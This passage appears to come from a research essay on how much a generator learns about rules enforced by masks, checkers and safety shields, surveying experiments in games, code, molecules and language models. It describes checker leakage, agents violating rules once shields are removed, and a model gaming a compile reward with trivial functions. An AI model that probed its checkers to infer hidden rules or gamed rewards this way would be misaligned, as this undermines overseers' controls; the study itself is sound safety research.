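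To measure separately how much the designer learns about one particular ban, suppose it knows the other three heights are legal and assigns a 50% probability to a ban on 240 mm.

| What the designer sees | Most it can reveal about the rules | Average information about the 240 mm ban |
|---|---|---|
| One finished riser | 2 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Pass or fail on one ordinary proposal | 1 bit | 0.25 bits |
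| The mask for one riser | 4 bits | 1 bit |

Each pass-or-fail result provides only 0.25 bits on average because the designer proposes 240 mm a quarter of the time. If the designer could choose to test that height, one result would settle the question.

A language model's mask can be far larger. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a permissive mask allowed 32,451 tokens at a single position. Showing the model this mask would tell it whether each token in its vocabulary is permitted, although many of those answers would be predictable from each other. Zhang and colleagues also report free_bits, the sum over all positions of the logarithm of the number of permitted tokens. It measures how much choice the mask leaves the model, not leakage.

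In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) study analysts who repeatedly check their findings against a holdout set, data kept aside for testing. Each check reveals a little more about the hidden data, and the analyst can use it to choose the next question. They prove that if all the answers together fit into $k$ bits, an event with probability at most $\beta$ for every fixed set of answers has probability at most $2^k\beta$ when the answers depend on the hidden data. The proof also works if the hidden object is a rule.

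Suppose the checker's cap is one of 1,024 equally likely values. A designer with no feedback has a 1 in 1,024 chance of naming it. After five pass-or-fail answers the chance is at most 32 in 1,024, or about 3%, and after ten the limit is 100%. A designer that can choose its proposals reaches these limits by halving the remaining range each time. A designer that keeps choosing from the same four heights doesn't reach them, because its proposals can't distinguish a cap of 205 mm from one of 235 mm. Dwork and colleagues also show that processing the answers further can't add information to them, so training for longer on the same saved feedback doesn't raise the limit.

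Dwork and colleagues' methods for protecting a holdout set suggest ways to limit leakage from a checker. One is to limit each answer to one bit and stop after a fixed number of failures. If a designer makes 1,000 proposals and the checker ends the job at the third rejection, all the answers together carry at most about 27 bits, instead of up to 1,000 without the limit. Dwork and colleagues also add random noise to some answers. A checker can't approve illegal stairs at random, but it could occasionally reject legal ones. Each rejection would then be weaker evidence of a rule, though some good designs would be lost.

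## Experiments: reinforcement learning under a mask

Researchers usually study reinforcement learning under a mask in games, where they know the rules exactly and a program can practice for millions of steps. The standard method computes its updates after applying the mask, so it gives no direct signal about forbidden moves. Game-playing programs trained this way often broke the rules once researchers removed the mask. DeepMind's MuZero also plays under a mask but reportedly learns to avoid illegal moves, probably because its training loss is different.

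### Harvesting resources without the mask

Huang and Ontañón used μRTS, a simplified strategy game on a square grid. Each player starts with one base and one worker near some resources. The agent earns a point when the worker harvests a resource and another when it returns the resource to the base. A game lasts at most 200 steps. At every step the agent gives an order with eight parts, including the map cell of the unit to command, the unit's action and the direction of that action. The base and the worker are usually the only units it can command, so an agent that picked cells at random would find one of them 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map, but only about 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

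The mask covered two of the eight parts, the unit to command and the unit to attack. An agent could still give a valid unit an impossible order, and had to learn to avoid this by trial and error. Huang and Ontañón trained agents on four map sizes, with four runs of 500,000 steps on each. They then removed the mask and let the trained agents play.

| Map | Points with the mask | Points without it | Invalid selections per game | Valid selections per game | Valid selections by random choice |
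|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 81 | 119 | 25 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 137 | 63 | 4 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 166 | 34 | 1.6 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 151 | 49 | 0.7 |

The invalid selections per game include 64 to 165 choices of a cell with no valid unit and up to 18 choices of a unit that didn't belong to the agent. The last two columns are calculations that assume every game lasted the full 200 steps.

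Huang and Ontañón concluded that an agent without its mask "still behaves to some extent". That describes the scores fairly, but an agent can score well without knowing much about the rule. An invalid order uses up one step and the game continues. The agents also had steps to spare. On the 16×16 map, 34 valid selections were enough for 17 points, whereas 200 valid selections under the mask produced only 40. The masked agents had probably run out of nearby resources, because some agents in another part of the experiment scored more on the smallest map by crossing to the other side to collect more.

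The agents did choose valid units much more often than random choice would. Preference could explain much of this, as it did for the designer that came to favor 180 mm risers. The base stays in one place and the worker travels between it and the nearby resources, so an agent could find a valid unit fairly often by usually choosing the same few cells.

Other agents trained without a mask and received a penalty for each invalid action. On the 4×4 map, agents with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40 points and chose a cell with no valid unit only about 0.02 times per game, so agents that could break the rule during training were able to learn it. On the larger maps, agents with the same penalty almost never made an invalid selection, but they averaged one point or less, so they had not learned the task. The masked agents had learned the task, but much less of the rule.

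The closest comparison group for the masked agents is the agents trained with neither a mask nor a penalty. On the three larger maps they also averaged one point or less, so they never did the same work as the masked agents. Some of the difference between the masked agents and random choice could come from leakage, but the experiment can't separate leakage from the effects of learning to harvest.

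Huang and Ontañón also trained agents with naive masking, in which unmasked updates could directly lower the scores of forbidden actions. These agents performed well, averaging about 60 points on the smallest map. But their training was less stable, and on the largest map they needed 49% of their training time to reach 40 points, compared with 18% for agents trained with masked updates. Huang and Ontañón did not test the naive-masking agents without the mask, so we can't tell from the results whether they learned the rule.

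In *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Hou and colleagues take a more favorable view of the naive update. They argue that it trains the masked policy and the original, unmasked policy in parallel. They propose another algorithm, which they recommend for most tasks, that draws actions from the masked policy but optimizes only the original one. To perform well without the mask, the original policy presumably has to avoid invalid actions. Builders who wanted to keep a designer ignorant would therefore have reason to avoid both methods, even if the methods sped up training.

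### Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues ran much longer experiments. They used three environments: Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions; a simpler version of it with 17; and a MiniHack task with 11 actions, where the agent must get through a series of rooms. They tested three kinds of neural network with four runs each, and the Craftax agents played for a billion steps. The masks came from the games' own rules. In Craftax, for example, a player can descend to the next floor only from a ladder, and only after killing at least eight monsters on the current floor.

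One set of runs measured how much probability the agents gave to descending where the mask forbade it. For agents trained only with the mask, this was about 0.3 to 0.5 during the first 200 million steps. An untrained agent gives all 43 actions equal probability, or about 0.023 each. Masked training had therefore made the agents more than ten times as likely to try descending where they weren't allowed to.

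This is the opposite of leakage. Shared weights can explain it, just as they could carry factory clients' preference for 240 mm risers over to houses. When an agent descends at a ladder, it learns that descending is valuable, and the higher score spreads to situations where descending is forbidden. But the result covers only one action in one kind of network. Zabounidis and colleagues chose descending because it is rarely possible but essential for progress, so its score probably spreads more than an ordinary action's would.

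In agents trained without a mask, the probability of descending where it was allowed fell below 0.0001 within 50 million steps and took over 100 million steps to start recovering. The paper's theorem predicts this suppression.

In the masked agents, the correlation between the network's activity in valid and invalid situations was about 0.8 or higher. Zabounidis and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the network hadn't learned features for telling the two apart.

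A network's features can be highly correlated between situations where the agent can descend and situations where it can't, and still distinguish the two. Suppose 255 of 256 features have the same values in both, and the last is active only when the agent can descend. The overall correlation could be close to 1, yet a probe that read the last feature would always be right. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a classifier inside a masked agent to predict which actions were valid, and it reached 99% accuracy. In the same experiment, the correlation for descending was about 0.65 to 0.7 early in training, not far below the 0.75 to 0.85 they found without the classifier. The accuracy figure may come from later in training, so the comparison is only suggestive. A probe on a frozen masked agent would be a better test.

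The classifier's accuracy isn't evidence of leakage either, and it is less impressive than it sounds because typically only five to eight of the 43 actions are valid. A classifier that always answered "invalid" would be right 81% to 88% of the time. A classifier trained inside an unmasked agent also reached 99%, which suggests that working under the mask didn't make validity easier to learn. But both classifiers were so close to perfect that this comparison could have missed a small benefit.

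The paper's most striking result is that agents trained only with the mask collapse without the true mask. In Craftax, those with the largest kind of network dropped from 45.6 points to −0.9. Zabounidis and colleagues describe this as the effect of removing the mask, but they measured it with predicted masks. They explain in an appendix that these agents collapsed because they had no trained classifier to predict the masks. If the predictions came from an untrained classifier, they would be arbitrary and could have blocked actions that the agents needed.

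The scores make this explanation plausible. All three kinds of network scored −0.9 in the full game, with almost no variation between runs. Craftax deducts 0.1 points for each unit of health lost, so a character that loses nine units and achieves nothing scores −0.9. An agent that only ignored the rules should do better, because Craftax treats an invalid action as doing nothing. It would waste many turns but still make some progress, as Huang and Ontañón's agents did. Even a trained classifier could produce harmful masks. With one training loss, agents scored 45.0 points using the true mask but 21.2 using their own predicted masks. With a better loss, the score dropped less, from 48.8 to 43.2.

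The collapse is therefore weak evidence about whether the masked agents knew the rules. Researchers could measure compliance more directly by letting the agents choose from all 43 actions and counting the invalid choices. The high probability of descending suggests that the masked agents would do badly on that test, at least for that action.

### How MuZero learns to avoid illegal moves

MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. Before each move, it searches a tree of possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest which moves to explore and estimate how good the resulting positions are. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, had a simulator of the rules and used it to mask illegal moves at every position in the tree. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) apply the mask only at the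 root of the tree, which is the actual position in the game. MuZero predicts later positions with a learned model and does not mask illegal moves there.

The MuZero paper explains that the search still works because the network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training games. If so, MuZero learned to obey rules that a mask had enforced, which Huang and Ontañón's agents largely failed to do.

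The difference probably comes from what MuZero trains its network to predict. The search visits promising moves more often than others, and MuZero records the share of visits that each move at the root received. It then trains the network to predict these shares. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, gives a loss that, in its usual form, is

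$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the share of visits and $p(a)$ is the network's probability, with no mask applied. The push on each score is therefore $\pi(a) - p(a)$. An illegal move gets no visits because the root mask excludes it, so its push is $-p(a)$. This is the same push that a forbidden option receives in fine-tuning on masked outputs with an unmasked update.

Suppose the stair designer used a search like this and started with a probability of 0.25 for each of its four heights. Of the search's 800 visits, 500 go to 180 mm (a share of 0.625), 200 to 160 mm (0.25) and 100 to 200 mm (0.125). The mask leaves 240 mm with zero, so the push on 240 mm is $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$. The push would be the same if most visits had gone to 200 mm, or if clients disliked the finished stair. Unlike the simpler methods of reinforcement learning, this one has no baseline that could cancel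 the push.

MuZero's network must also avoid illegal moves in positions that it only simulates. During training, it starts from a position in a recorded game, simulates the next five moves that were played, and learns to predict the search results for each position that followed. When MuZero played the game, a mask removed the illegal moves from each of those searches. The network can therefore learn to avoid illegal moves in simulated positions without a mask there.

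Schrittwieser and colleagues mention this learning only in an appendix, and they don't report how much probability the trained network gives to illegal moves. Some indirect evidence suggests the amount is small. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, and its Go play kept improving when its searches lasted up to 100 times longer than in training. The search would probably have been weaker if it had spent much of its time on illegal moves, but a few might have done little harm, especially if the network gave the resulting positions low values.

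"Rapidly" is also relative to a very large amount of training. For each board game, MuZero trained on one million batches of 2,048 positions, or about two billion positions in total, although the same position could appear more than once. We can't infer from this claim how many masked stairs a designer would need in order to learn the cap.

The explanation also doesn't imply that MuZero can tell an illegal move from a terrible one. The target is zero both for illegal moves and for legal moves that the search never visits. The network may therefore follow the rules without representing legality separately from quality. In a reply to a reader of *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser (2020) adds that MuZero can also work when it is allowed to make illegal moves, because it learns that they lead to low values. It would then directly experience what happens when it breaks a rule, which it doesn't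 under a mask.

MuZero differs from the μRTS agents in its games, use of search, scale of training and loss, so comparing the two can't prove that the loss made the difference. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of MuZero, one with the usual loss and one that applies the mask before computing it, then measure how often each network suggests an illegal move. The theory predicts that only the first would be directly trained against illegal moves.

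Knowing that a restricted designer was trained by reinforcement learning under a mask is therefore not enough to predict leakage. If its builders add a MuZero-style search and train the designer to predict the search results, they should expect it to learn about forbidden options much as it would from fine-tuning.

### Removing a safety shield

Researchers often make robots and other agents act safely by using a shield, a checker that blocks actions likely to lead to danger. Some shields only block the action, while others also give the agent a negative reward, which provides more information than a mask alone.

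In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds in a two-player version of the video game Snake. The shield looked a limited number of steps ahead and blocked an action if its risk was too high compared with the safest alternative. They then compared the final policies of the shielded agents with those of agents trained without one.

Shielded agents performed better during training in every case. But in most of the experiments, their final policies produced more unsafe behavior than those of the unshielded agents. This was true whether the shield only blocked actions or the agents also received negative rewards for blocked actions. Könighofer and colleagues concluded that a shield used during training is probably also needed afterward.

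The agents used deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. If a shield blocks an action without a penalty, the agent never learns that the action is dangerous. Suppose a stair designer used this method with a separate estimate for each height, all starting at zero. If clients score every permitted height at −0.2, 240 mm looks best once the checker is off, because its estimate is still zero. If clients score the permitted heights at 0.2 instead, 240 mm looks worst. The designer's choice doesn't depend on knowing about the cap in either case.

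It's more surprising that the penalties didn't solve the problem. One possible reason is that shielded agents rarely got into dangerous positions and so never learned to escape them. Without the shield, an agent that had learned that many actions are forbidden could still make one mistake, end up in such a position, and then behave unsafely.

The shielded agents did worse than agents that had learned from their own crashes, but they may still have learned something about safety and improved on their own starting point. Snake also differs from building design. An agent that crashes in Snake loses reward even if nobody has told it the rule, whereas a 240 mm riser may score well in a simulation that measures only comfort and cost. So removing the checker from a designer's training would not teach it the cap unless something else penalized illegal stairs.

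More recent papers discuss removing shields but offer less direct evidence of the effects. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that a shield can be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy, or kept if that policy has no safety guarantee. Discarding the shield is risky if "optimal" means optimal with the shield in place. The devoted stair designer, for example, never breaks the rule while its mask is on.

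In the grid-world experiments in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield acts as a mask that keeps the agent from slipping into lava or being caught by an opponent, so the agent might not need to learn the safety rule while the shield is active. The paper describes this as a benefit, because the agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning to stay safe by trial and error. An unshielded agent in the lava game earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training, so even direct experience of violations doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to avoid them.

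To help an agent act safely without its shield, developers can give it more feedback. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a method in which a person blocks dangerous actions and the agent receives a penalty for each one, gradually learning to avoid actions the person would block. The survey also suggests using a shield early in training and gradually removing it as the agent's own policy becomes safe.

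*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) explains how such a transition can work. If developers switch the shield off suddenly, the agent is likely to depend on it too heavily. They can instead apply the shield with some probability at each step and lower that probability over time. Whenever the shield is off, the agent can take a forbidden action and learn from the negative reward that follows. Builders who want a designer to stay ignorant of the rules would need to keep the checker active throughout training and leave blocked attempts out of the reward.

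## Experiments: fine-tuned models with the mask removed

Fine-tuning should teach a generator more about a rule than reinforcement learning under a mask does, because an ordinary imitation update lowers the probability of every option that never appears in the examples. The obvious experiment is to fine-tune a generator on its own masked outputs, switch the mask off and count the violations. Most of the studies below differ from this, usually because their legal examples came from people or databases rather than a masked generator. They still show how much of a rule a network can learn from permitted examples alone. In two studies that counted legal outputs, models trained this way followed the rule 56% and 68% of the time without a checker.

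### Scores with and without a mask

In *BenchCLAMP*, Roy, Thomson and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to translate ordinary sentences into formal expressions, such as database queries. The models had between 220 million and 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 examples, 5,000 examples or a full training set. Each was tested with and without a mask that enforced the grammar of the formal language. The mask raised scores by 2.7% on average after training on 500 examples, but by less than 1% after training on the full set. Roy and colleagues concluded that the full data was "nearly sufficient to learn the constraint system".

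That conclusion may be too generous, because the scores measure how good the answers were, not how many followed the grammar. A mask improves the score only if the model would have broken the grammar and the masked output is better. If a model broke the grammar in 10% of its outputs, and the mask turned one in ten of those into a correct answer, its accuracy would rise by one percentage point.

The mask also blocked some correct answers. Roy and colleagues built several of the grammars from training data, so those grammars lacked some constructions the test required. On TreeDST, a set of conversational requests, the grammar excluded 3.7% of the correct answers. The largest model, trained on the full set, scored 90.7% there without the mask and 90.3% with it. An unmasked model may therefore violate the grammar fairly often even when the mask raises the average score only slightly.

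Another test gives a better idea of what the models missed. It used T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model trained on 500 examples, to compare a mask built from those same examples with one built from the full training set.

| Mask | Accuracy on SMCalFlow | Accuracy on TreeDST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 59.6% |
| Built from the model's own 500 examples | 45.6% | 62.3% |
| Built from the full training set | 46.3% | 64.2% |

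The mask in the middle row added about three points, though it contained little information that the model hadn't already seen. The model had therefore failed to learn some of the grammar that could be inferred from its own examples. The comparison slightly favors the mask, because Roy and colleagues built sorting expressions by type into the procedure that produced it, while the model had to learn the types itself. With 5,000 examples, a mask built from the model's own data added 1.6 points on SMCalFlow and 1.0 on TreeDST.

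The models did much worse on two tasks that involved diagramming the grammar of an English sentence. A legal output had to account for every word, and even fine-tuned models often broke this rule. Roy and colleagues didn't publish unmasked scores for these tasks, partly because their scoring tools couldn't handle the invalid outputs. A similar rule for a stair designer would be that the risers must add up exactly to the height between two floors. Each riser could look normal while the total was wrong, so a designer might learn the 220 mm cap from examples long before it learned to meet the total.

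### Training on a model's own masked samples

GrammarRL is closer to a restricted designer's situation, because the model learns from its own masked outputs through unmasked updates. Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into glosses (a written notation for sign language), assigning scientific abstracts to subject areas, and picking out the names of people, places and organizations. Scores rose by 9.8 points on average. Gains ranged from 1.0 to 22.8 points, with the largest for the 1-billion-parameter model on glosses.

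Tuccio and colleagues kept the mask on in all of these tests, before and after training, so the gains show only that the models got better at choosing among permitted outputs. The theory doesn't settle how the models would perform without the mask either, because GrammarRL's baseline and penalty both weaken the pressure against forbidden tokens.

One example from the paper suggests how a model might learn about a rule through the choices the mask permits. The untrained 1-billion-parameter model assigned an 82% probability to starting a gloss with "THE". The mask allowed this because some legal glosses begin with those letters, but "THE" alone wasn't legal. The mask then forced the model to complete the gloss as "THEREFORE-DESC", using tokens to which the model had assigned almost no probability. The trained model avoided this problem in the same sentence.

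The stair designer could learn about the pitch limit in the same way. A 220 mm riser forces it to choose a longer going, which might not fit the client's floor plan. After enough low scores, it may stop combining tall risers with tight floor plans. It would then have learned a consequence of the pitch rule from legal stairs and their rewards, even with a masked update.

The reward affects how often a model avoids such traps. GrammarRL combines two rewards, one for outputs to which the original model assigns high probability and one for outputs from which that model could reconstruct the input. "THEREFORE-DESC" appeared 7 times per 2,000 test sentences with only the first reward and 36 times with only the second. Tuccio and colleagues don't give the count for the untrained model, so it isn't clear whether training reduced these errors overall.

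Even an unmasked test of these models would be hard to interpret, because the prompts contain part of the rule. The gloss prompt lists 50 of the 16,120 permitted terms, selected for similarity to the words in the sentence. The prompt for names lists 80 suggestions, and the prompt for abstracts contains every permitted subject label. Each prompt also includes one to 20 worked examples. A model could produce legal outputs by copying from this material. A cleaner experiment would remove both the mask and the lists, then compare the trained model with an otherwise identical model trained under a permissive grammar.

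### Programs that compile

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, measured compliance without a mask. Their rule was that a Python function must compile, which here means only that its syntax is valid. They extracted 713,000 functions from GitHub code, filtering out any that didn't compile, and trained a language model with 117 million parameters on the collection. The model apparently learned Python from this collection alone, since they built a new vocabulary for it and trained it for ten days.

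Every example followed the rule, but only 56% of the trained model's functions compiled. About 30% of all its functions failed with Python's general "invalid syntax" error, and the other failures fell into many smaller categories.

Korbak and colleagues then trained the model further on its own functions. They drew samples, ran each one through the compiler, and gave those that failed a weight of zero, so the model learned only from those that compiled. The weights on the others kept the model close to its original style. This stage used 250 updates of 2,048 samples each. It raised the share of functions that compiled while making them only slightly shorter and simpler. Korbak and colleagues plot the improvement but don't state a final rate.

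This second stage closely resembles fine-tuning a designer on its own approved work. The main difference is that the compiler checked finished functions instead of masking each step.

The split in the training loss between the rule and everything else suggests why the second stage could help when 713,000 legal examples were not enough. Functions written by people differ from the model's own in many ways besides compiling. The model's own successful functions, weighted as Korbak and colleagues weighted them, differ from its usual output only in that they compile. For a model that succeeds 56% of the time, that difference amounts to 0.84 bits per function, and at the start of the second stage it is all the model has left to learn. A designer's own corrected stairs may therefore reveal more about a rule than the same number of legal stairs by other designers.

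Korbak and colleagues didn't test that prediction directly. They also suggest that the second stage would probably help less if the first stage used more data or lasted longer, in which case the model would eventually learn much of the same thing from other people's legal work.

A follow-up, *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021), extends the method to models that respond to a prompt. Before this training, GPT-Neo, a general-purpose model, wrote code that compiled 40% of the time when given a function's name and arguments. The same kind of training improved this rate. GPT-Neo could already write idiomatic Python, so training here strengthened a rule the model had partly learned.

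### Molecules with the valency check switched off

Programs that design molecules offer a cleaner test of learning from legal examples, because researchers often train them only on chemical databases. Researchers also often pair these programs with a checker. Each kind of atom has a valency, the maximum number of bonds it can form, which is four for carbon. *GraphAF* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2020) adds atoms and bonds one at a time. If a new bond would exceed an atom's valency, the checker rejects it and the generator draws again.

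Shi and colleagues trained GraphAF to imitate real molecules, without using the checker in that stage. They then generated 10,000 molecules with the checker off and counted how many were chemically valid.

| Training data | Number of molecules | Valid without the check |
|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 134,000 | 67% |
| ZINC250k | 250,000 | 68% |
| MOSES | 1.9 million | 71% |

With the checker on, all three versions produced only valid molecules. Nobody gave the network the valency rule in words or numbers, and it had no earlier training that could have covered chemistry, so whatever it learned about valency must have come mostly from the examples. Shi and colleagues don't report results for an untrained version, which would be the natural baseline.

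The MOSES model scored only four percentage points higher than the QM9 model, although MOSES has about 14 times as many molecules. This isn't a pure test of data quantity, because the datasets also contain different kinds of molecules. QM9's molecules have at most nine atoms other than hydrogen, compared with up to 30 in MOSES, so generating a QM9-type molecule leaves fewer opportunities for a mistake. The MOSES model may therefore have learned the rule considerably better than the four-point difference suggests.

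How a generator learns may matter more. When Shi and colleagues switched off the check in GCPN, an earlier program that used reinforcement learning, only 20% of its molecules were valid. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but GCPN also used a different kind of network, and other design choices could explain some of the gap.

GraphAF could have provided a better comparison. Shi and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to make its molecules more useful as drugs, with the checker on and a small penalty for each bond that broke the rule. They report 100% validity afterwards, but only with the checker on. Switching the checker off again would have shown whether the same network had gained or lost knowledge of the rule.

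Some other molecule generators apply the chemical rules only to finished designs. *Flowette* (2026) describes several, including MoFlow, which weakens or removes excess bonds until the molecule is valid and then keeps the largest connected piece. Flowette also corrects its molecules at the end, which leaves the trained network unchanged. The network can't learn a rule from this correction unless someone later trains it on the corrected molecules, although it may already have learned much of the rule from its original training examples.

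### Chip layouts and other engineering designs

A chip manufacturer's design rules set limits such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum space between two shapes. These rules change as manufacturing methods change.

*DiffPattern* (2023) separates these limits from the generator. A neural network first generates a topology, the arrangement of shapes on the chip without their exact dimensions. A conventional solver then searches for dimensions that satisfy every rule on width, spacing and area, and it can turn one topology into many legal layouts. *DiffPattern-Flex* (2025) keeps this separation and notes that engineers can change the design rules without retraining the network.

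A stair designer could work in a similar way. It would choose the shape of the staircase, such as a straight flight or two flights with a landing, and a solver would choose the riser and going. The designer's outputs would contain no riser heights, so training it on them couldn't directly teach it to avoid 240 mm risers. The outputs could still carry some information about the riser limit if people saved only the shapes for which the solver found a legal solution. A low limit requires more steps and a longer staircase, so the saved designs for small rooms would have no straight flights.

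*SCALE* (2026) uses a generator that produces detailed layouts. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model, to fill in hidden shapes in 1,000 pieces of real chip layouts. They gave it neither the design rules nor labels showing which layouts broke them. Because they wanted to train a second model to recognize violations, they counted it as a success when the generator's layouts broke many different rules.

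This shows that a generator can learn to produce realistic layouts without reliably following the rules. The evidence that the rules hadn't leaked would be stronger if every piece in the training data had been legal. Layouts often contain violations until engineers fix them, so the model may have copied some of its mistakes from its examples.

*Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (2023) argues more generally that engineering generators ignore constraints because they usually train only on valid designs. Learning a constraint this way is like learning to tell two categories apart after seeing only one of them, so the paper recommends adding designs that break the rules. The argument fits the violations that remain in models trained only on valid examples, though "ignore" is too strong for GraphAF, which followed the valency rule in about two thirds of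 its molecules.

The precision of a rule probably affects how easily it leaks. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether image generators that learn by removing noise from pictures could learn relationships such as the one between the height of the sun and the length of a shadow. The generators learned coarse relationships but struggled with fine ones. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the training objective, which is incompatible with following such a rule exactly.

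The pitch limit for stairs has a coarse part, that taller risers go with longer goings, and a fine part, the exact limit. Using the rule safely requires both, because a 220 mm riser is legal with a 245 mm going but not with a 240 mm one, which gives a pitch of about 42.5 degrees. The result for images may not carry over to a designer that chooses from a short menu, where forbidden combinations are absent from the data. It's more relevant to a designer that sets dimensions on a continuous scale.

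### What a compliance rate shows

The rates of 56% and 68% are for whole outputs, and a single mistake makes an output illegal. If a function has 100 tokens and the chance of a fatal mistake is the same at each one, an error rate of just 0.6% per token lowers the success rate to 56%. A stair designer that has reduced its use of 240 mm risers from 25% to 1% has learned most of the rule, but only 67% of its forty-flight buildings would be entirely legal. To compare leakage between short and long designs, researchers would need to report violations per choice as well as per design.

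A high compliance rate can be misleading too. Korbak and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded the model whenever a function compiled. The success rate rose quickly, but most of the functions shrank to a single line. In another version, the reward also depended on how likely the original model was to write the function. The model trained this way eventually reached perfect compliance by writing the same short function every time.

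Neither result requires much knowledge of Python's syntax, just as a stair designer that always chose 160 mm would comply without knowing the cap. Breaking the violations down by type doesn't solve this problem, because the model that wrote one-line functions and the model that kept its variety both made fewer errors of almost every type. A very short function has little room for any kind of error. A better test would give the designer a cramped site where tall risers are useful, then check whether it uses the permitted heights near the cap and still avoids the forbidden ones.

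Compliance can also improve for a rule that nobody enforced. After the second stage of training, code from Korbak and colleagues' model violated Python's style guide slightly less often, although the compiler doesn't check style. The researchers suggest that code that compiles also tends to have better style. If a checker enforced only the riser cap, a designer might produce more stairs that satisfy the pitch limit, because lower risers make a stair less steep. Better results on a test of the pitch limit would then be an effect of the riser cap.

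### Rules the model already knew

A model trained on much of the internet may already follow a rule before the experiment starts. Netz, Reimer and Rumpe (2024), in *Using Grammar Masking to Ensure Syntactic Validity in LLM-based Modeling Tasks*, measured how often models did so for the grammars of two specialist languages developed at their university. One describes the structure of software in a notation similar to Java, and the other states technical requirements in a restricted form of English. Without any training, they gave each model a task and some sample texts in the language, then checked whether its answer was grammatical.

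| Model | Software diagrams, no mask | Structured English, no mask |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 46.5% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 24.6% |

Llama 3's rates rose to 92.6% and 90.3% with a mask. They didn't reach 100% because the masking software didn't support some keywords in the grammars. Netz and colleagues couldn't apply a mask to GPT-4o, which is closed to outside developers.

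GPT-4o's starting rates for the two languages differ by about 50 percentage points, most likely because it had seen a great deal of Java and very little text resembling the structured English, though the two grammars may also differ in difficulty. If GPT-4o were fine-tuned on legal diagrams and 76% of its later diagrams were grammatical, that figure alone would not be evidence that the training had taught it anything, because the rate might have been just as high before.

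Subtracting the starting rate removes most of this problem, but it can hide leakage in a model that already follows the rule almost all the time. Such a model can learn little more about when to obey from permitted examples. The examples could still change its other knowledge of the rule, for example by confirming that a regulation it once read about applies to the current job, and a compliance test wouldn't detect that change.

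Prior knowledge is also a practical problem for anyone who builds a restricted designer from an ordinary language model. They would have to filter building regulations out of the original training data or start with a network trained only on technical examples, as GraphAF was. Otherwise, a low measured rate of leakage could mean that the designer knew the rules from the start.

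## Experiments: from obeying a rule to stating it

A stair designer may avoid 240 mm risers but be unable to state the height limit or use it in another task. Nobody seems to have tested whether a generator trained on masked outputs can state or reuse the rules it follows. Researchers have tested this in language models trained on other examples, such as distances between cities and choices between safe and risky options.

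### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, started from a problem close to the restricted designer's. If developers remove a dangerous fact from a model's training data, the model might still work it out from hints scattered across the remaining documents. They call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model has to combine many examples, and out-of-context because none of those examples are in the prompt.

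In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. The training data included about 5,000 examples for each place. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added up to 200 km of random error to each distance, so no single example was enough to identify a place.

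They then asked a kind of question the model had never trained on. It named the right city 56% of the time. The baseline was how often the model gave that answer regardless of which label the question contained, which can't average more than 20% with five cities. The model could also use what it had learned. Asked which of five foods was common in City 50337, it put 57% of its probability on the right one, even though the wrong ones came from nearby countries.

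The other four tasks hid different kinds of fact. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| What the model learned to predict | Hidden fact | How well it stated the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of 19 arithmetic functions | Each function's formula | Stated most of the simple formulas, struggled with complex ones |
| Whether sums of hidden ones and zeros were odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% probability on the right value, against 50% by chance |
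| Single flips of four coins | How biased each coin was | Above the baseline, but low |
| Outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Above the baseline, but low |

The model gave the right formula for $x-1$ about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to state $x+5$. It often answered $x+1$, $x+2$ or $x+3$ instead, so it had apparently learned that the function adds a small number without being able to say which. In another case, the hidden city was Ankara, but the models answered Istanbul even when the researchers supplied distances to other places in Turkey. Treutlein and colleagues attribute this error to the original training, which had left the models with a strong bias toward famous cities.

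A stair designer might fail in both ways. When asked for the cap, it might answer 210 or 230 mm. If its original training included the English guidance and the hidden cap was 230 mm, it might answer 220 mm, just as the models answered Istanbul.

The coin task suggests that tests for leakage should compare probabilities across models. Half the models were trained on coins with a 70% bias and half on coins with an 80% bias. When asked which bias their coin had, all the models favored 80%, so a single model's answer couldn't reveal its training. But the models trained on 80% favored it more strongly. By comparing the probabilities, Treutlein and colleagues correctly sorted 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. A stair designer might likewise answer "no" when asked whether it knows of a cap, yet give "yes" a higher probability than its twin does.

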